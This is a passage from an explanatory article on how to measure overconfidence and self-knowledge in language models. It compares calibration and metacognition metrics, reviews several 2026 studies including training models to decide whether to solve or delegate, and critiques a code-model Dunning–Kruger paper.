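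Dividing a split-design slope by the reliability is simpler but requires a good estimate of the reliability. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared five models across four benchmarks and four scaffolds, the software through which a model does its work. The estimated reliability of the differences between models was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. Dividing a slope of −0.10 by the estimate would give −0.40, but dividing it by the upper limit would give −0.11, so the correction is close to useless with so few models.

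The last remedy is to group tasks by a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the model's own results. Michael and colleagues did this with LifeEval, whose difficulty comes from actuarial tables. Most tasks have no such tables, so researchers often use other models' results instead. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) defines an item's difficulty by how many of three other models solved it, which gives four levels.

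A difficulty ranking can depend heavily on which models produce it. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) divided eight reference models into two groups of four and had each group rank mathematics problems by difficulty. The two rankings correlated at 0.85 on one problem set but only 0.52 on another. A ranking this noisy places many easy problems among the hard ones and vice versa, which makes any real trend in overconfidence look weaker. Human ratings have a different weakness, since tasks that are hard for people can be easy for models.

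### What counts as success

A benchmark can count a task as solved if the model succeeds on a single attempt, on at least one of five, or on a majority of five. The choice of definition can change whether the model counts as overconfident.

Suppose two models each forecast that they will solve 60 of 100 tasks. The steady model always solves the same 40 and never solves the rest. The erratic model has a 40% chance of solving each task.

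| Success means | Steady model solves | Steady model's overconfidence | Erratic model solves | Erratic model's overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt succeeds | 40 | +20 | 40 | +20 |
| Any of five succeeds | 40 | +20 | 92 | −32 |
| At least three of five succeed | 40 | +20 | 32 | +28 |

The tester has to state the definition when asking for the forecast. "Can you solve this?" could reasonably mean any of the three.

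Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, counted a model as able to solve an open-ended mathematics problem if any of five attempts was correct. For multiple-choice science questions, they required a majority of the five to be correct, to discount lucky guesses. With ten options, a model guessing at random would get at least one of five attempts right 41% of the time, but a majority less than 1% of the time. As a result, their mathematics and science results describe different kinds of ability.

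The number of attempts is part of the definition of success, as well as a way to reduce noise. If a problem counts as solvable when any of five attempts succeeds, a problem that the model solves 20% of the time will count as solvable in 67% of tests. Someone who asks for a single answer will get a wrong one 80% of the time.

### Wrong marks and leaked questions

If a grader rejects a fraction f of correct answers and accepts a fraction g of wrong ones, the expected score is

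X = T(1 − f) + (1 − T)g

With f = 10% and g = 5%, a true success rate of 80% becomes a score of 73%, and a true rate of 20% becomes 22%. A perfectly calibrated model would look 7 points overconfident on the easy tasks and 2 points underconfident on the hard ones, the reverse of the usual hard–easy effect. But graders may make more mistakes on unfamiliar material. If a grader rejected a fifth of the correct answers in rare programming languages and none in common ones, a calibrated model that was right half the time in the rare languages would score 40% and look 10 points overconfident there, where people expect overconfidence.

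More attempts and split designs don't remove grading errors, because the same grader marks everything. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, separates errors that shrink with more items, prompts or repetitions from errors that depend on a fixed choice, such as the scoring method. Testers can reduce the second kind only by using several methods. If they don't, they should report how much the result depends on the choice. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing also found that typical reported standard errors are 40% to 60% too small. If a standard error is half what it should be, the true error variance is four times the estimate, and the reliability of the 500-question test drops from 0.96 to 0.86.

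People can recheck a random sample of the marks, separately for each kind of task, to estimate f, the fraction of successes marked as failures, and g, the fraction of failures marked as successes. If X is the fraction of all attempts marked as successes, the corrected success rate is (X − g) / (1 − f − g).

Leaked test questions usually bias the score upward. Suppose a model would solve 60% of new tasks and forecasts 65%. If a fifth of the test questions were in its training data and it gets all of those right, it scores 68% and looks 3 points underconfident, although it is 5 points overconfident on new tasks. Item-by-item confidence may hide the problem, because a familiar question can raise the model's confidence along with its score. The calibration then looks good but won't carry over to new tasks. If stronger models remember more of the leaked answers, the leak will also make overconfidence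 look more concentrated among weak models than it is.

The best protection is to use questions written after the model's training data ends. To test models on programming, Yang and colleagues took LiveCodeBench problems only from contests held after the models' reported cutoff dates.

### Training a model to assess itself

Yang and colleagues mainly asked whether training can teach a model to recognize which problems it can solve. Before attempting a problem, the model had to choose whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger system.

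Without special training, every prompted model chose to solve more mathematics problems than it answered correctly, including models from the GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 families. This alone is weak evidence of overconfidence, because a model with an 80% chance of solving each problem might sensibly attempt them all, and its attempt rate would still exceed its accuracy by 20 points. The programming results are stronger evidence. Two small untrained models delegated at most 2 of 722 problems, though they solved no more than about 17% of the hard ones.

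For the training experiments, they used six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Each model attempted every training problem five times, and the results gave each problem a label, "solve" or "delegate". They then compared two ways of teaching the model to predict these labels:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce a given output. In one version this was just the label. In two others it was an explanation followed by the label, with the explanation written either by the model itself or by a stronger teacher.
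- In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own explanation and decision, and received a reward of +1 if the decision matched the label and −1 if it did not.

Untrained models often chose "solve" in all 16 of their trial responses to a problem, so every response earned the same reward and the models had nothing to learn from. For four of the six models, Yang and colleagues therefore began reinforcement learning with only the problems where the decisions varied.

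The table averages their results over the six models. Macro-F1 measures the quality of the decisions on a scale from 0 to 1. It gives equal weight to "solve" and "delegate", so a model can't score well by always choosing the more common one. The last two columns show problem-solving accuracy after training as a percentage of accuracy before training.

| Training | Macro-F1, math | Macro-F1, science | Solving ability kept, math | Solving ability kept, science |
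|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.48 | 100% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning, label only | 0.48 | 0.39 | 33.7% | 19.9% |
| Fine-tuning, own explanation | 0.71 | 0.61 | 88.4% | 87.6% |
| Fine-tuning, teacher's explanation | 0.71 | 0.62 | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.82 | 0.64 | 100.8% | 102.0% |

Label-only training destroyed most of the ability the models were supposed to be assessing. In mathematics, two models kept more than 80% of their accuracy and the other four kept less than 14%. One likely reason for the loss is that training on one-word outputs disrupted the models' tendency to work through a problem.

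Reinforcement learning's advantage could have been partly due to its damaging the models' solving ability less than fine-tuning did. Yang and colleagues checked this on two of the models by modifying fine-tuning to preserve that ability, for example by updating only a small set of added parameters or mixing in ordinary problem-solving. Some of these versions kept nearly all of the ability, but the models trained with reinforcement learning still made better decisions. In the main comparison, reinforcement learning's lead on science was small, and fine-tuning with explanations did better there for the largest model.

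### Why trained models need a fresh test

Training can change what a model can do, so labels made beforehand may no longer describe it. Yang and colleagues therefore had each trained model attempt the test problems again and judged its decisions against the new results. Over three rounds of label-only training on science, one model's decisions agreed more and more with the original labels, while their agreement with labels from its new attempts fell. The model was losing its ability to solve the problems, but a tester who used only the old labels would have concluded that its self-knowledge was improving.

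Fresh labels alone are not enough either, because a model that could no longer solve anything could get every decision right by always delegating. The tester also has to report how much of the model's solving ability remains.

Average accuracy can also hide changes if a model starts solving some problems and stops solving others. After reinforcement learning, 4.5% of the labels differed from those of the original model. To estimate how many would differ by chance, Yang and colleagues had the original models attempt each problem 32 times. If a problem has probability π of receiving the label "solve", two independent tests of an unchanged model will give it different labels with probability 2π(1 − π). This probability averaged 5.4% across problems, so the observed changes were no larger than chance would produce. The test could still have missed a real change in up to 2% or 3% of the labels.

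The trained decisions reflected more than general difficulty. On the programming problems, which were not used in training, the decisions correlated with the model's own success rate even after controlling for an unrelated model's success rate, with partial correlations of 0.22 to 0.32. The partial correlations with the unrelated model's success rate, controlling for the model's own, were 0.04 to 0.09. On science questions, agreement among five sampled answers predicted success better than the trained decision did for both models tested, with a macro-F1 of about 0.75 compared with 0.64 and 0.69. However, that method requires five full answers, whereas the trained model decides before solving anything.

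### The right total from the wrong decisions

One of the fine-tuned models chose to solve 82.4% of the mathematics problems and could in fact solve 81.8%. Judged by those totals, it was overconfident by only 0.6 points. Yet only 79.0% of its decisions were right, compared with 87.8% for the same model after reinforcement learning. These three figures are enough to work out how its decisions were distributed, per 100 problems:

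| | Could solve | Could not solve |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to solve | 71.6 | 10.8 |
| Chose to delegate | 10.2 | 7.4 |

The model could have solved more than half of the problems it delegated, and it attempted most of the ones it could not solve. Its decisions were right more often than random choices made at the same rates, which would have been right about 71% of the time, so they contained some information. But always choosing to solve would have been right 81.8% of the time, more often than the model was.

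## Choosing a measure of self-knowledge

*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani et al., 2026) surveys research on whether language models can judge their own knowledge. It reports that studies reach opposite conclusions and that researchers disagree on how to define the ability. The conflicting conclusions probably come partly from the choice of statistic, because the same confidence ratings can score very well on one measure and very poorly on another.

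*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) illustrates this with two imaginary models. A constant model gives 90% confidence to every answer and gets 90% right. A varied model gives 95% confidence to its right answers and 60% to its wrong ones, and gets 80% right. The table shows both models' scores on measures that this section explains.

| | Constant model | Varied model |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 0 | 8 points |
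| Expected calibration error | 0 | 16 points |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.090 | 0.074 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Normalized metacognitive information | 0 | 1 |

The constant model has perfect calibration and no discrimination, like the earlier model that gave every task 50%. The varied model is more useful because every answer it rates 60% is wrong.

### Overconfidence and expected calibration error

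Let f be the stated probability that an answer is right, and let c be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then:

overconfidence = average f − average c

Overconfidence, which is average confidence minus success rate, measures whether confidence is too high overall. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) calls it the "confidence–correctness gap" and uses it to test whether six frontier models know how well they can match answers to the ages of the people who wrote them. It can mislead because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on tasks that it solves 60% of the time, and 50% on an equal number of tasks that it solves 80% of the time. Its average confidence and success rate are both 70%, so its overconfidence is zero, even though it is more confident on the tasks it solves less often.

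Expected calibration error (ECE), which Xu and colleagues used, prevents this because it averages the size of the gap within each confidence group:

ECE = Σ (Nⱼ / N) × |average f in group j − accuracy in group j|

Here Nⱼ is the number of answers in group j and N is the total. The model in the last example has an ECE of 30 points. ECE measures how closely a model's probabilities match its accuracy, but its value depends on how the answers are grouped, as GPT-5.2's bunched ratings showed.

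ECE also tends to be too high on small tests, because chance creates gaps between confidence and accuracy, and ECE averages the absolute sizes of those gaps, so they can't cancel. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 80% confidence to 20 answers, its accuracy on them will differ from 80% by 7 points on average. A test with ten groups of about that size could therefore produce an ECE of several points for a model with no calibration error. Comparing two models' ECEs is only fair if the tests are about the same size.

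### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = average of (f − c)²

It measures how good the probabilities are overall, and lower scores are better. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, explain how to split it into three parts:

Brier score = O + C − R

- O, the outcome index, is c̄(1 − c̄), where c̄ is overall accuracy. It is largest when a model gets half its answers right.
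- C, calibration, is the average of (fⱼ − c̄ⱼ)² over all answers, where fⱼ is the confidence stated for a group and c̄ⱼ is the group's accuracy. It is zero when calibration is perfect.
- R, resolution, is the average of (c̄ⱼ − c̄)². It is large when answers with different ratings have very different chances of being right.

(The split is exact only if every answer in a group has the same rating.)

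For the constant model, O is 0.09 and both C and R are zero, so the total is 0.09. For the varied model, O is 0.16, C is 0.074 and R is 0.16, so the total is 0.074. The varied model therefore has the better Brier score, although the constant model has the better ECE.

This ranking would change if the constant model were more accurate. If it got 95% of its answers right and always stated 95% confidence, its Brier score would be 0.048, better than the varied model's, though its confidence would still not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This is because the Brier score includes the outcome index, which depends only on accuracy. Reporting the three parts of the score separately keeps a tester from mistaking a more accurate model for one with better self-knowledge.

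### AUROC and its dependence on performance

AUROC measures whether confidence can pick out the answers that need checking:

AUROC = P(f for a right answer > f for a wrong one) + ½ P(the two are equal)

The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". To draw the curve, a tester picks a confidence threshold and finds what share of right answers and what share of wrong answers lie above it. The curve plots one share against the other at every threshold.

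Adding ten points to every rating leaves AUROC unchanged, unless some ratings reach the top of the scale and become tied. Fleming and Lau recommend AUROC over the ordinary correlation between confidence and correctness because a general tendency to give high or low ratings can change that correlation. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* reports both measures.

AUROC has a different weakness. It falls as performance falls, even if self-knowledge stays the same, because weaker performers guess more often (Guggenmos, 2021, *Measuring metacognitive performance*).

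Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, makes it possible to calculate by how much. It applies to tasks with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative. The hit rate is the share of positive sentences that someone calls positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative sentences that they call positive. Two quantities then describe their performance:

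d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. In this formula, c is the decision criterion, not the outcome of an answer. Someone with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% has a d′ of 2 and a criterion of 0. Someone with rates of 93% and 31% also has a d′ of 2, but a criterion of −0.5. The second person can tell the sentences apart equally well but is more inclined to answer "positive".

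The theory assumes that each sentence gives the observer a piece of evidence, x. This evidence follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered at d′/2 for positive sentences and −d′/2 for negative ones. An unbiased observer answers "positive" whenever x is above zero. An ideal observer also bases its confidence on how far x is from zero, which uses all the available information.

An ideal observer with a d′ of 1 answers about 69% of items correctly and has an AUROC of about 0.66. An ideal observer with a d′ of 2 answers about 84% correctly and has an AUROC of about 0.80. Both judge their own answers as well as anyone could with the same evidence, so a tester who compared them by AUROC alone would wrongly conclude that the abler one had better self-knowledge. The same problem arises with people, which is why *Skill and self-knowledge* measured metacognitive efficiency as well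 as sensitivity.

### Meta-d′ and the M-ratio

Maniscalco and Lau introduced meta-d′ in 2012 to correct for performance. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need in order to produce the confidence ratings that the tester observed. Dividing it by the actual d′ gives the M-ratio:

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

Suppose a model gets 84% of its answers right, which gives it a d′ of 2, but its AUROC is only 0.66. An ideal observer with a d′ of 1 would have the same AUROC, so the model's meta-d′ is about 1 and its M-ratio is about 0.5. In practice, researchers fit meta-d′ to the full pattern of ratings rather than to AUROC alone.

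The M-ratio measures how much of the available information the confidence ratings reflect. A value of 1 is ideal, and both observers in the example above would score 1. Values above 1 are possible when someone gains information between answering and rating, for instance by realizing that they misread the question.

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) used the M-ratio to test three models from 2025 on three tasks with two possible answers. The models decided whether a sentence or phrase was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether someone had removed a "the" from a sentence. They gave each answer together with a confidence rating from 1 to 5, and each item had its own conversation. Each model judged 20,000 items in the first task and 10,000 in each of the others.

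| Task | Model | d′ | AUROC | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3.24 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 3.27 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 2.52 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 2.30 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 1.26 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
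| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 1.24 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

Every model used most, but not all, of the information it had. AUROC and the M-ratio ranked the models similarly within a single task but disagreed more across tasks. GPT-5's AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.87 while its M-ratio hardly changed, so someone looking only at AUROC would think its self-knowledge was much better on some tasks than on others. Across all nine results, AUROC and d′ had a rank correlation of 0.9.

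AUROC and M-ratio can rank results in opposite orders. DeepSeek on the sentiment task had a higher AUROC than Mistral on the speech-or-writing task (0.80 versus 0.67) but a lower M-ratio (0.69 versus 0.77). Servajean and Servajean attribute this reversal to the difference in d′.

Differences in d′ are probably only part of the reason, because the models used the full rating scale only on the sentiment task. On the other tasks, many answers had the same rating, and ties pull AUROC toward 0.5. Given their meta-d′ values, DeepSeek and Mistral would have had AUROCs of about 0.83 and 0.77 if their ratings had varied continuously. DeepSeek would still have scored higher, but by less than half the actual gap.

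### Acting on uncertainty

In another experiment, Servajean and Servajean tested whether models take their uncertainty into account when they answer. Their prompt warned that one of the two answers was risky, and they looked for a shift in the criterion c. GPT-5 became more reluctant to give the risky answer in every task. On the speech-or-writing task, its criterion moved from −1.21 when one answer was risky to 1.00 when the other was. Mistral's criterion moved only from −0.27 to 0.15.

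A shift in the criterion alone does not show that a model's answers depend on its uncertainty about each item, since the model could switch answers at random. Random switching would lower d′, but avoiding the risky answer only when the evidence is weak would not. In 19 of 27 comparisons between risk conditions, d′ did not change significantly. One of the exceptions was GPT-5 on the missing-"the" task, where d′ differed by about 40% between conditions, so the criterion shift there is harder to interpret.

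### The M-ratio also depends on performance

Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on existing data from people. To check that the measures were valid, he made a small share of the confidence ratings less accurate, and all 17 scores fell. He then compared each person's scores on easy and hard items in three data sets totaling 970 people. Ideally, a measure of self-knowledge would not change with item difficulty. From the hardest items to the easiest, AUROC rose by about 2.3 standard deviations and meta-d′ by about 2.5, while the M-ratio fell by only 0.18. The M-ratio therefore removes most of the dependence on performance but slightly overcorrects. It also rises a little when people give higher confidence ratings overall.

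Guggenmos found the same slight decline in a database of 6,912 people, with a slope of −0.08. He calculated the M-ratio from half of each person's answers and d′ from the other half, so that a lucky d′ would not affect both sides of the comparison, as it does in a shared-score analysis. Anyone who plots models' M-ratios against their performance needs to split the data in the same way.

The decline weakens Servajean and Servajean's example of opposite rankings. DeepSeek's d′ on the sentiment task was 0.95 higher than Mistral's on the speech-or-writing task. If the M-ratio also falls by 0.08 for each unit of d′ in language models, that would explain nearly all of the difference between DeepSeek's M-ratio of 0.69 and Mistral's of 0.77. The sentiment task alone is better evidence that Mistral used its information more fully, because the two models had almost the same d′ there, while DeepSeek's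 M-ratio was 0.69 and Mistral's was 0.90.

Dividing by d′ also makes the M-ratio unstable when performance is near chance. Guggenmos looked at people who had given at least 400 answers and performed clearly above chance. Even in this group, 2.4% had negative M-ratios and 4% had ratios above 1.5. Subtracting d′ instead of dividing by it avoids the instability, but Guggenmos and Rahnev found that the difference depends much more on performance than the ratio does.

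Very easy tasks are also a problem because they produce few errors to analyze. The models got about 95% of the sentiment items right, so 20,000 items produced only about 1,000 errors per model. Servajean and Servajean chose that number after running simulations. Rahnev found that people's M-ratios on different days correlated at only 0.42, even with 400 answers per day, though some of the day-to-day variation may have been real.

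Despite these faults, Servajean and Servajean note that Rahnev still considers the M-ratio a good default. It is a reasonable choice for tasks with two possible answers, as long as the tester also reports d′ and treats small differences in M-ratio between models with very different d′ as uncertain.

### Normalized metacognitive information

Most work that people give language models does not consist of choosing between two answers. Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, proposed a measure that works for any task. It starts with the uncertainty about whether an answer is right, measured as entropy in bits. If a model's accuracy is p, the entropy is

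H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This is 1 bit when p is 50% and 0.47 bits when p is 90%. Metacognitive information is the amount by which the entropy falls, on average, once someone knows the confidence rating. Dividing it by the original entropy gives the share of the uncertainty that confidence removes:

normalized metacognitive information = (H − average entropy given the rating) / H

The constant model scores 0 because its ratings remove no uncertainty, and the varied model scores 1 because its ratings remove all of it. This measure ignores both calibration and direction. A model that gave 60% to all its right answers and 95% to all its wrong ones would also score 1, although its AUROC would be 0. In small samples the estimate is too high because some ratings will look informative by chance. Cacioli corrects for this by shuffling the ratings among the answers 2,000 times and subtracting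 the average score of the shuffled data.

Normalizing by entropy does not remove the effect of performance. The next table compares the two ideal observers on every measure.

| | d′ of 1 | d′ of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69% | 84% |
| Overconfidence and ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| AUROC | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| M-ratio | 1 | 1 |
| Normalized metacognitive information | 0.06 | 0.19 |

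Normalized metacognitive information is three times as high for the more able observer, although both use their evidence perfectly. It is far below 1 for both. With two possible answers, an observer who knew their answer was wrong would have given the other one, so even ideal confidence cannot remove all uncertainty about whether the answer is right unless accuracy is perfect.

Dayan also proposed dividing by the information that an ideal observer with the same d′ would provide, which corrects for performance as the M-ratio does. The same confidence ratings can look very poor or very good depending on the divisor. In an example from *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition*, the ratings carry 0.14 bits, which is only 16% of the 0.88 bits of uncertainty but 2.5 times the 0.056 bits that the theory predicts for an observer with that d′. Open-ended questions have no d′, so only the entropy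 version is available for them.

### Three versions of one result

Cacioli's study shows how both the choice of measure and the marking of answers can go wrong. It tested four small open models on 5,000 trivia questions and 3,000 questions from the Natural Questions dataset. Each model answered every question at seven temperatures, producing 224,000 answers in total. Confidence was the average log-probability the model assigned to the words of its answer, and an automatic scorer compared each answer with a list of acceptable ones.

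The original version, from March 2026, used the M-ratio and reported that models ranked very differently on self-monitoring and accuracy. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026) cited this in April as a finding of "fully inverted rankings". But the M-ratio requires a choice between two answers, which open-ended questions do not offer. Cacioli had treated "correct" and "incorrect" as the two options. Both d′ and meta-d′ then came from the same table of confidence and correctness, so their ratio had to be close to 1. The small remaining differences reflected whether confidence varied more among right or wrong answers, and did not measure efficiency.

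In July, Cacioli replaced the M-ratio with normalized metacognitive information, and the models' ranking reversed. Mistral-7B, the least accurate model at 43%, now had the most informative confidence on the trivia questions (0.33), while Gemma-2-9B, the most accurate at 60%, had the least informative (0.14). The rank correlation between accuracy and the new measure was −1.00.

Cacioli interpreted this cautiously. A more accurate model might make subtler mistakes, which would be harder for any confidence signal to detect. The paper also warned that four models are very few. (If accuracy and self-monitoring were unrelated, four models would line up in exactly opposite orders one time in 24.)

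Later that month, Cacioli found that the scorer had caused much of the pattern. It often marked correct answers wrong when they appeared in long replies, and it missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. After a partial correction, the correlation was −0.80 on the trivia questions and 0.00 on Natural Questions. With four models, chance would produce a correlation of −0.80 or lower one time in six.

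Marking correct answers as wrong lowers measured accuracy. It can also make confidence look more informative if long replies have a lower average log-probability, because the false errors then come with low confidence. This probably happened with Mistral, whose self-monitoring score fell by 0.12 to 0.14 in each of four subject areas after the correction. No other model's score changed by more than 0.024.

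Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, had already used the same kind of scorer on three of the four models, and a human check of 1,200 judgments found that the scorer missed 30% of correct answers. Cacioli argued that these errors would not change the order of the results, because a model gives the same wordy replies at every temperature. That is reasonable when comparing one model's results at different temperatures, but it does not apply when comparing a wordy model with a terse one. A human check needs to estimate the scorer's error rate for each model separately.

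Several findings survived the correction:

- The most informative model scored about twice as high as the least informative. Gemma-2 was the lowest on both sets of questions.
- All four models had their least informative confidence on science and technology questions. Before the correction, this was true of only three.
- Raising the temperature lowered accuracy in every model but hardly changed how informative confidence was in three of them.
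- Models with more informative confidence gained more from declining the questions they were least sure about.

These results are still provisional because a further human check found that 18% of the answers the corrected scorer rejected were right, and this error rate was 2.4 times as high for some models as for others. The newer measure, normalized metacognitive information, ranked the four models in the same order as AUROC on both sets of questions.

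### Matching the measure to the question

No measure in this section corrects for performance on open-ended tasks. Fleming and Lau describe another approach, equalizing performance by adjusting the difficulty, as in the experiment with dots on a touchscreen, and then comparing AUROCs. A tester could do this with language models by giving each model tasks of which it solves about 70%. As in a split design, the attempts used to choose the tasks should be separate from those used to measure performance. The drawback of matching is that the models face different tasks, and wrong answers may be easier to recognize on some tasks than on others.

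| Question | Task format | Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is confidence too high overall? | Any, with stated probabilities or a predicted total | Overconfidence | Opposite errors cancel |
| Can people take the probabilities at face value? | Any, with a probability for each item | ECE | Depends on the grouping and is too high on small tests |
| How good are the probabilities overall? | Any, with a probability for each item | Brier score, reported in three parts | The total rewards accuracy |
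| Can confidence pick out the answers to check? | Any, with a rating for each item | AUROC | Rises with performance, and ties pull it toward 0.5 |
| How much of its information does the model use? | Two possible answers | M-ratio, reported with d′ | Unstable near chance and not fully independent of performance |
| How much does confidence reveal about correctness? | Any, including open-ended | Normalized metacognitive information | Rises with performance and ignores direction |
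| Does self-monitoring differ between models on open-ended tasks? | Open-ended, with success rates matched | AUROC | The models face different tasks |
| Does the model answer more cautiously when errors cost more? | Two possible answers, with varied risks | Shift in the criterion c | Hard to interpret if d′ also changes |

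## Testing whether weak models or hard tasks bring more overconfidence

The claim that language models show a Dunning–Kruger effect could mean that weaker models are more overconfident than stronger ones, that each model is most overconfident in the subjects it is worst at, or that overconfidence rises as tasks get harder. Testing each of these requires a different comparison.

| Claim | What to compare | What to hold fixed |
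|---|---|---|
| Weaker models are more overconfident | Different models | The tasks and the prompt |
| A model is more overconfident where it is weaker | Subjects, within one model | The model and the prompt |
| Overconfidence rises with difficulty | Easier and harder versions of a task | The model and the kind of task |

Weaker models can be more overconfident than stronger ones without any model being more overconfident in the subjects it is worst at. For example, a strong model might overestimate its success by 10 points in every programming language and a weak model by 30. A model's weak subjects also aren't necessarily hard. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* defines difficulty relative to a whole population of solvers, and a model can do badly at something most other models do well.

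A study's sample size also depends on whether it compares models or tasks. Asking six models 29,000 questions each measures their scores very precisely, but it gives only six data points for testing whether weaker models are more overconfident. Pooling all the answers into one statistic doesn't help. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) studies agents that state their confidence at every step of a task, and warns that a pooled score mixes real foresight with differences in task difficulty and in how far along the agent is.

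### The study of code models

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* reports that weaker models are more overconfident, and that models are more overconfident when working in rarer programming languages. The six models tested, released between 2023 and early 2025, were GPT-4o, o1, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Phi-4, Phi-3 and Mistral 7B.

The researchers measured confidence in two ways. In one, the models rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 1. In the other, the models saw pairs of questions and picked the one they were more confident of answering. The researchers used Elo, the chess rating system, to turn these choices into a score for each question. They rescaled the scores so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1, then subtracted accuracy from the average score as if both were shares of right answers.

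But the choices contain no information about how many questions a model expects to get right. If the scores spread evenly around the middle, their average after rescaling is about 0.5 for any model. A model with 90% accuracy then looks 40 points underconfident, and one with 30% accuracy looks 20 points overconfident, even if both can predict their own accuracy exactly. The study found that the better models looked underconfident on this measure, but the rescaling alone could have produced that result.

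The paper's main statistics contradict its conclusion. If weak performers overestimate themselves more, overestimation should correlate negatively with performance, but the reported rank correlation is +0.775. The paper also reports that overestimation is higher for the better models and languages.

The tables label overestimation "AC − RC", which apparently means the stated ratings minus the rescaled pairwise scores. If so, overestimation is calculated without using accuracy. Where the pairwise scores vary little, a positive correlation between overestimation and accuracy would then mean only that models state higher confidence where they are more accurate, which is a sign of some self-knowledge.

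The paper also gives identical correlations and p-values for the 37 languages and for the six models. The smallest p-value, about 2 × 10⁻⁸, is impossible with six models. They can be ordered in only 720 ways, so even a perfect rank correlation has a p-value of 2/720, or about 0.003. Without ties, six models also cannot produce the reported rank correlation of 0.775 (the nearest possible value is 0.771). With 37 data points, a correlation of 0.775 gives almost exactly the published p-value. The figures therefore probably describe the languages, and probably appear in the rows for models by mistake.

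To get more than six participants, the researchers also treated personas, paraphrased prompts and repeated samples from a model as separate participants. The correlation was highest, at 0.82, for the repeated samples. But every sample from one model has the same competence, so differences between their scores are due to chance. The scores therefore have zero reliability, and a shared-score analysis gives a slope of −1, the largest possible artifact, however accurate the model's self-estimates are.

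Another table reports correlations of up to 0.80 between a language's popularity ranking and the models' confidence. The paper presents this as evidence of greater overconfidence in rare languages, but confidence alone cannot show that, because overconfidence also depends on accuracy.

The remaining evidence, plots of stated confidence against accuracy, shows the largest gaps in languages such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon, where accuracy was low. COBOL had 1,000 questions, so luck in its score can't explain much of its gap. This is reasonable evidence that the models' confidence fell by less than their accuracy did in languages they were bad at. There is less evidence that weaker models are more overconfident. Mistral and Phi-3, the two smallest models, had clear gaps between confidence and accuracy, but six models that differ in size, age and developer cannot establish a trend. The difference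 between languages was less apparent for Mistral and Phi-3, because both did badly and were overconfident in almost every language.

Researchers have compared language models with the Dunning–Kruger effect since at least 2023. That year, in *The Confidence-Competence Gap in Large Language Models*, Singh, Devkota and colleagues gave nine models 40 questions each and counted confident wrong answers. GPT-4 was highly confident on all 40 and got 15 wrong. The study is now of historical interest only, because counting confident errors does not test whether overconfidence depends on competence.

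### A simulated null test

A tester can find out how much of a slope luck would produce by running the same analysis on a simulated model that knows itself perfectly:

1. Estimate how much true accuracy varies between subjects. Observed accuracies vary too much because of luck, so multiply each one's distance from the average by the square root of the reliability.
2. Use these adjusted accuracies as both the simulated model's competence and its confidence.
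3. Draw right and wrong answers at random, with the same number of questions in each subject as in the real test.
4. Run the original analysis on the simulated results, with the same ranking, grouping and rescaling.
5. Repeat this a few thousand times and see where the real slope falls among the simulated ones.

Suppose accuracy in the code study's 37 languages averaged 70% with a standard deviation of 10 points. With that study's question counts, the simulated slopes would average about −0.04, and nearly all of them would lie between −0.12 and 0.03, so an observed slope of −0.4 would be too steep to be due to chance. With only 20 questions per language, the simulated slopes would average −0.5, and an observed slope of −0.4 would not be evidence of a real effect.

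The test also detects errors that aren't caused by luck. If the tester simulates several models with perfect self-knowledge and rescales their pairwise choices as described above, the slope across models is close to −1.

A simpler version keeps the model's real confidence ratings and draws each outcome with the stated probability. This works well for testing whether the ratings could be calibrated. But if the real ratings vary too little between subjects, the simulated competence will too. Luck then accounts for more of the variation in simulated scores, which makes the false slope steeper, and the test can miss a real effect.

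A slope outside the simulated range could still arise because every model's confidence responds only weakly to its competence. The tester can check this by running a second simulation in which that response is equally weak for all the models.

### LifeEval and known probabilities

In May 2026, Michael and colleagues published LifeEval, a test whose scores are not affected by luck. A typical question describes an American man who has lived to at least 25. The model guesses his age at death and states the probability that the guess is within five years of the truth. Other questions vary the sex, the minimum age or the margin, which can be 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.

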